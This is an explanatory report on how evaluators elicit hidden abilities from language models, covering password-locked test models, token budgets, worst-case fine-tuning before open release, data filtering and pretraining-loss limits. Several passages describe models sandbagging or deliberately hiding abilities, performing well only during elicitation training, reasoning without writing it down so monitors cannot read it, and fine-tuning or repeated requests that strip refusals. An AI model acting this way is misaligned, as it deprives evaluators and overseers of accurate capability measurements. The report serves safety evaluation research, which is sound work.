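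| Elicitation method | Original model | Password-locked | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| One worked example | 81.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Ten rounds of questioning by a weaker model | 76.5 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| 64 steps of training on unrelated chat | 32.0 | 31.4 | 3.3 |
| Two steps of training on a weaker model's answers to the task | 23.5 | 61.4 | 7.8 |

Training on unrelated chat removed the password lock almost completely: the locked model then did about as well as the original model after the same training. But the training also cut the original model's score by more than half, so an evaluator who used only this method would have underestimated even a model with no lock.

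The hardened model resisted every method in the table. After 512 steps of chat training, eight times the standard amount, it reported 40% of the hard flaws. A developer that had stopped at 64 steps would have wrongly concluded that the model could barely find these flaws. The model still named the withheld flaws in its written reasoning about as often as the original model did, so anyone with access to that reasoning could have discovered the concealment. Finke and colleagues expect future models to be able to do such reasoning without writing it down.

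Reinforcement learning is also less dependable than Greenblatt and colleagues' results for programming suggest. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that it failed to recover strongly hidden abilities in 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, although supervised fine-tuning on good examples recovered them quickly. Combining the two methods may help when good examples are unavailable. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models by fine-tuning them on a weak model's work, then applying reinforcement learning with the weak model as grader.

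### How far the results carry over

A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than a real model with an unused ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models to do the hidden task well, so elicitation only had to recover a well-trained skill. A base model may have the necessary knowledge without having been trained to apply it to the task, much as Qu's small models had separate skills that they could not yet combine. Success on a password-locked model does not show that a method would work on such a base model.

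Locks added late in training may also be unusually easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, locking half of the functions from the start. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks locked by later fine-tuning, but the amount was still small. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the way researchers build a test model strongly affects the results of methods that examine its internals.

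In other respects, eliciting the ability may be harder in the test models than in the real case. The test models are trained not to show the ability, whereas nothing suppresses an ability that later training never brought out, and a few examples in the prompt may be enough to elicit it. The hardened model is therefore probably a poor guide to how much fine-tuning an ordinary base model needs, though still a useful warning of how hard elicitation could be when a developer or model is trying to deceive the evaluator. A model that sandbags for its own reasons could be harder still, because it might recognise the elicitation training and perform well only during that training. Redwood Research's conditions for a valid bound would then not be met.

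These experiments are therefore most useful for rejecting methods. If a method cannot recover an ability that researchers know is there, a developer should not rely on it to show that a model is safe. A method that succeeds has passed a minimum test, and the developer still has to check whether it used enough training and suitable demonstrations.

### Testing earlier versions

The rules of the auditing game barred the blue team from identifying the original model behind each test model, because the team could then have compared their scores. Cedar was made from a 70-billion-parameter model but performed like one with 8 billion, so the comparison would probably have revealed its underperformance. A developer normally knows which original model each of its own models came from, so it can run the same evaluation on the base model and after each stage of post-training, and investigate any large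 drop.

The best argument from sandbagging for testing base models is that a network trained only to predict text has not been trained to refuse or rewarded for appearing less capable than it is. It is harder to be sure that a helpful-only model isn't hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues suggest that anti-refusal training might remove only the open refusals and leave hidden underperformance, and that a failed attempt to erase dangerous knowledge could have a similar effect. A base model saved before any of this training would avoid both problems.

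A base model could still underperform without deliberately hiding its abilities, for example by losing track of a long task or imitating mediocre human work. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Evaluators should therefore be as suspicious of a low score from a base model as from any other version, and try the same remedies, starting with worked examples and fine-tuning.

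Comparing versions also misses an ability that later training has both strengthened and hidden, as with the chess program rewarded for close games. Both versions may score low, so the developer sees no drop to investigate. Only elicitation on the final model can reveal such an ability. The developer can fine-tune the base and final models on the same demonstrations of the dangerous task and compare the results. If the final model then scores well below the base model, its training has either damaged or hidden the ability, and the developer should keep trying to elicit it before assuming it is gone.

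## How far measured ability rises with elicitation effort

Evaluators have no password that unlocks a real model's full ability, so they can only measure its score, put more effort into elicitation, and measure again. Several teams have done this with commercial models, and the gain depended heavily on which version of the model they started from.

### GPT-4 from base model to agent

A study that METR published in March 2024 found that GPT-4's base model made a weak agent. METR had access to the base model and two later releases, so it could separate the effect of OpenAI's post-training from that of its own work. It gave each version the same simple scaffold, which could run commands and Python code, and tested it on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering hard questions with help from the web. The base model's prompt also included a short demonstration of how an agent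 behaves.

METR then kept the June 2023 release and improved the agent around it, switching to OpenAI's chat format and adding tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. Finally, METR had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among them.

| Version of GPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
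| June 2023 release, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, all of METR's improvements | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. An evaluator who had tested only the prompted base model would have reported a success rate about an eighth of the best agent's.

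The measured gap between the base model and the release may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and picked some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 agent had already had some success. The 8-point gain may be an underestimate. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's commercial service, and hacking and machine-learning tasks made up just 3% of the weight. OpenAI had probably already trained the model on work like the other 97%, so there may have been more room for improvement on dangerous tasks.

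A more elaborate scaffold can also lower a score. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so a poor result with one scaffold is weak evidence about the model's ability.

### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of 8 points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of 8 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such gains into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose that a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some enhancement, and that a model without the enhancement would need compute *C′* to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then:

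`CEG = C′ / C`

Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those benchmarks is more than 20. The table gives this and some of the other estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
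|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches, remembers and retries | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
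| Instruction and preference training (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 in following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Same |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many more organisations could afford. They suggest that developers activate protections before a model reaches the capability level considered dangerous, because later enhancements could make it more capable.

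They ran no experiments and do not have high confidence in any single estimate. The measure also exaggerates gains on tasks where extra pretraining helps little. If a model ten times as large follows instructions hardly any better, even a modest improvement from post-training converts into an enormous amount of compute. InstructGPT's post-training produced a huge gain in following instructions and none on many tests of language ability, which fits the view that post-training mostly brings out what a base model already has. Gains that bring out existing ability still count towards a capability threshold.

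### Larger token budgets

METR's agents in 2024 could read and write up to 500,000 tokens per task, and they had stopped improving by the time they reached that limit. By late 2025, limits of this size were a serious problem for tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) reports that for about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

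Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, which would add about 22 points if each doubling added 5 (an invented figure). An average attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

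AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The horizon also appeared to grow about 60% faster from one model to the next at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is rough because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task in AISI's set, which takes a person 12 hours. A separate exercise supports the finding that measured ability depends on the token budget. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

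Some of this gain comes from letting the model finish the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI systems may use more compute because they take on larger tasks, or because they use more on a task of the same size. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task rises with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for a danger threshold. In that case, the evaluator only has to raise the limit.

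Results outside cybersecurity are mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study used a simple scaffold, summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to read at once, and let the models submit many answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the upper end of the usual range in published evaluations.

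| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
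| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The first two gains are uncertain, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already use generous token limits there. When AISI measured from a baseline of 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens.

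Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on every benchmark, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the model's ability, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct. As with pass@k, the gain is most useful to someone who can check the answers.

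The gap between results from small-budget and large-budget tests has grown in cybersecurity, where newer models make better use of large budgets, but it has not grown everywhere. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the improvement may not continue for all software engineering tasks. These 2026 measurements all start from post-trained models, so they don't establish how far base models lag behind. GPT-4's base model scored one-sixth as high as the released model with the same scaffold, but a newer base model with agent records in its midtraining data could be much closer to its released version.

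An attacker can also use several models. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, estimates that pooling models gives an error rate 54% lower than the best single model's at the same cost, and 82% lower with a further correction for testing each model only once. These estimates are for a collection of models, so even a perfect test of one base model would not have bounded the result.

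### Worst-case fine-tuning before an open release

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a 117-billion-parameter reasoning model, for anyone to download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before the release. The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to simulate this attacker.

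The training started from a nearly final version of the model, which had already gone through extensive post-training. One round of reinforcement learning against refusals brought them close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities. Further training aimed to improve its performance in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking exercises, with access to a command line.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, the team used a helpful-only version of o3. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with human experts where it had their scores.

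One biology test consisted of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of the model meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

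The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. That lead is doubtful, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final release version, puts o3 first on the same test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model trailed o3 by 1.2 points. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

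Training barely helped in cybersecurity. On professional-level exercises, the improvement was within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that the tuned model finished 3 points below o3. None of the models could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues say training helped more in biology because most of the gain there came from removing refusals and improving browser use. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the tasks, and browsing rarely helped. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early, and it had already had extensive general training in those skills.

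Other methods, including better scaffolding and supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successes, added no more than 4 points. The team also estimated how many attempts per exercise would raise the success rate to 75%, by fitting this formula:

`pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)`

*p* is the chance of success on one attempt. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and a smaller α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. At an α of 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. The estimate was 367 attempts, which Wallace and colleagues consider feasible for searching open-source code but probably too many for an unnoticed attack on a live system.

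OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, and the company released the weights. It also argued that the release would add little to what attackers could already get, since another open model came close on most of the biology tests. The team had not fine-tuned the other open models, and doing so would probably have raised their scores, which strengthens the argument. But this kind of comparison can justify one release after another while capabilities across the industry rise towards dangerous levels. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers must also consider the absolute risk.

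In the one important outside check on the test, METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, so a great deal depended on the fourth, which tested whether the model could find errors in protocols. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can see that OpenAI made a serious effort at elicitation, but they cannot check how close the result came to the threshold.

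The score could probably have been higher, because the training data were limited, the scaffolds were simple, and the team did not try further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The results also describe the open models of mid-2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before it. AISI made no special effort at elicitation, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. In the same month, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights and found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

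### Why open weights change the answer

The filters, monitoring and bans that protect a closed product don't apply to someone who downloads a model's weights. The refusals trained into the model remain, but a competent team can remove them without making the model less capable, as the gpt-oss experiment showed. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, on hacking tasks by repeating the request a few times, without any training.

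For an open model, the relevant score is the best that a capable attacker could reach, even if the released version scores low, because any user can turn that version into the elicited variant. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider a range of possible modified versions and treats adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but one person who removes them can share the modified weights with everyone else.

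A developer cannot recall an open model when elicitation methods improve, so a score just below a threshold is much less reassuring for an open release than for a closed one. This is especially true when the token budget alone can change a time horizon from 2 hours to 14. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate the worst case for such a release.

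*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the more basic weakness, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test a fine-tuned variant of any model that customers can fine-tune. Closed models still differ from open-weight ones, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, filter the fine-tuned model's answers and close the service if something goes wrong.

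### Removing knowledge before pretraining

If anyone can undo the safeguards that post-training adds, a developer might do better to change the base model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. The simplest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version, used for the last part of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

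One study measured knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the standard multiple-choice version, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. The study therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, though the filtering had not affected their general abilities.

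For comparison, the researchers took the unfiltered model and suppressed its knowledge with circuit breaking, the same type of training that made abilities harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game*. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. But even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, while it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could resist. An evaluator who tested only the finished models would have rated the two safeguards about equally, even though circuit breaking was much easier to remove.

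This is good evidence that what a base model has learned limits which abilities someone can bring out later with little effort, since an attacker has to teach whatever is missing. But the limit depends on the attacker's budget. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less than the million-dollar effort that Wallace and colleagues imagined, and used 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the models' original training. A determined attacker could train for much longer.

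A partial filter may also achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, not to refuse, and then compared the two. They found no sign that the cut had weakened gpt-oss in biology.

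Filtering has a more basic weakness when someone can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one did. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. The attacker would have to find the right documents first, and could often read them without a model's help. Filtering should therefore work best for rare knowledge that is hard to find. It is less promising for hacking, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming that developers want the model to learn.

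## Pretraining loss as a measure for limits

What a base model has learned affects how easily someone can later bring out a dangerous ability, so a limit on the base model could constrain every version built from it. Task scores are a poor basis for such a limit because they depend on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and a low score may only mean that the evaluator stopped too early. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because the model does not have to perform a task. The evaluator measures how much probability the model assigns to each token of an existing text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss, among other measures, to set limits that no AI developer would cross.

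### What the number measures

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model predicts "really", "like" and "chocolate" in turn with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40% (invented figures). The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.92. The loss is their average, 1.30, and the perplexity is about 3.7.

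Small differences in loss matter more than they appear to. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76, roughly the range of OpenAI's published figures, raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. These probabilities multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens the model with the lower loss assigns the actual text about ten billion times the probability.

But a lower loss does not guarantee more right answers. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to each of two yes-or-no questions a probability of 55%. It gets both right, with an average loss of 0.60. A second model gives one correct answer 95% and the other 45%. It gets the second question wrong, but its average loss is lower, at 0.42, because it gave the first correct answer such a high probability.

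### OpenAI's figures and proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process: training a network to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to track loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a common measure of progress. His argument is close to the premise behind judging the base model, that pretraining supplies most of the ability and later training makes it usable.

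OpenAI evaluated its models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. The table shows the values reported in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and the probabilities they imply.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
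| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | About 45% or more | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model near 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could conceivably come as early as 2027. He doubts work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

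Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once they met the milestone, developers would set the next limit. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

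He concedes several drawbacks. Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's values cannot be compared directly with other companies'. Written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Loss also does not show which tasks a model can perform, so it is useful only to someone who believes that falling loss brings new abilities.

Part of any text is unpredictable however good the model is, so loss has a floor, and no one knows how low it is. Near that floor, a small fall in loss could represent a large improvement. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only a twentieth if it were 0.30.

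The most serious of these problems for a dangerous-capability threshold is the missing link between loss and specific tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss on a software company's code may be a reasonable guide to programming ability, and so to some kinds of hacking, but it is a much worse guide to biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had lost their knowledge of biological threats but not their general abilities, so a test on code could easily have missed the difference. Pachocki's limits concern general intelligence and people's ability to oversee it, so separate thresholds would still be needed for particular dangers.

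### How fast loss is falling

OpenAI published pretraining loss values for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to the data, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

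The rate at which pretraining loss falls matters when choosing a limit. At 0.156 a year, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman of OpenAI similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

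The earlier data fit gw's account quite well. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in 2023, and o3 was still at 0.902 in 2025. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, and the decline has sped up less clearly since, as one would expect if part of OpenAI's sudden improvement was catching up. This evidence doesn't show how fast loss will fall from here.

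Some of the change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published values may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and that newer models may do better on code simply because their developers trained them on more of it.

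Cotra, Denain and Cunningham say that more data would help. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power used to train each model. If loss fell about as much as expected from the increase in computing power, the acceleration would mostly reflect larger training runs. If it fell faster, the cause would be better methods, which other developers could perhaps copy cheaply. Losses on several kinds of text, adjusted for the change of tokenizer, would test Ord's explanation.

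Measures of what finished models can do have not moved in step with pretraining loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links a 2024 acceleration in that index to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own index showed a matching change.

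Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes. On this account, OpenAI's progress came from different mixtures of better base models and better use of output tokens at different times, so the index could rise steadily while loss moved in bursts. METR presents the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its reports.

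### Equal loss and unequal ability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. He calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

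The table gives the examples listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's capability index. For scale, Lifland notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and an internal Anthropic model scores 186.3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
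| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

(The Claude losses come from different data and do not compare with the OpenAI ones.)

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, so a regulator who ranked them by loss would have put it first, even though it had the second-lowest index score, 12 points below o3.

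Pretraining loss still helps predict scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without the reasoning training that produced o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. The comparison is rough, because the two models may also have differed in other parts of their post-training. But it fits the idea that improving either the base model or the post-training raises the score when the other stays about the same.

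These figures cannot refute the claim that post-training only brings out what the base model already has, because the evaluator measures loss before reinforcement learning starts. Two products that share a base model therefore have the same loss, even if later training leaves one more capable. We would expect the same figures whether o3's skills were latent in its base model or created by later training.

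To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to test the base models. It could sample each base model hundreds of times on the tasks that o3 solves and GPT-4o does not, or measure how much information fine-tuning has to add before the model solves them. Evidence from repeated sampling suggests that the answer would vary by task, because training mostly makes models more reliable on tasks they could already solve occasionally, but sometimes lets them solve new ones. Part of the 22 points probably comes from o3 using more tokens on each answer.

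A limit based on loss is unreliable on either view. Suppose a regulator had seen GPT-4o score 127 at a loss of 0.904 in 2024 and decided that models at that loss were acceptable. Within about a year, the same limit would have allowed a model that scored 149. If the additional ability was latent, the base model was already more dangerous than its score suggested, and its loss did not show by how much. Loss could set an upper bound on capability only if someone knew the most that any future post-training could get out of a base model at a given loss.

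### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how quickly the meaning of a given loss changes. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. For each one he measured the base model's loss on text from after its training data ended, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula for the finished model's score on Epoch's index:

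`score = a + b · (base model's loss) + c · (release date)`

The number *c*, which estimates how fast scores rise at constant loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued at constant loss. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a mixture, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its curve.

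At that rate, a limit that permits models scoring 150 today would permit models scoring about 164 in two years. A developer coalition could tighten the loss limit every year, but that wouldn't change the loss of base models already trained, and people would keep getting better at post-training them.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. Halving it might still be worthwhile. The real effect could be smaller, because developers barred from improving their base models would put more money and researchers into everything else. The formula does not identify what caused the improvement at fixed loss, because release date stands in for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and training on the outputs of stronger models, among other things. All 19 models were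 reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones.

Kaplan worries about this shift of effort for reasons of safety as well as speed. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to satisfy its grader in ways nobody intended. A cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025) had already pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were basing rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other methods.

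But lowering loss also carries a risk. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. If so, a limit on how low loss can go might keep models dependent on reasoning that people can read, even as reinforcement learning made them more capable. Nobody has shown which of the two effects would be larger. The evidence suggests that loss is better suited to Pachocki's purpose of keeping AI within people's ability to monitor it than to predicting whether a finished model can complete a cyberattack.

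A cap would also not restrict research. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers could find better training methods while the cap was in place, then train models well past the limit soon after it was lifted.

### Comparing developers and gaming the number

Tokenizers are the simplest obstacle to a common limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 80. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.80 per token. A model that splits it into 125 tokens has an average of 0.64 and would appear to have fallen below Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window, although it predicts the text no better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would penalise Anthropic.

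Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. A common test text is harder to arrange. Kaplan says only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company used its own code. A shared dataset would have to stay out of every developer's training data, perhaps held by a third party, and be replaced regularly.

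Developers could also manipulate the result. Companies usually want good scores on capability tests for the prestige, but a cap would give them a reason to score badly, since a bad score would mean fewer restrictions. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is.

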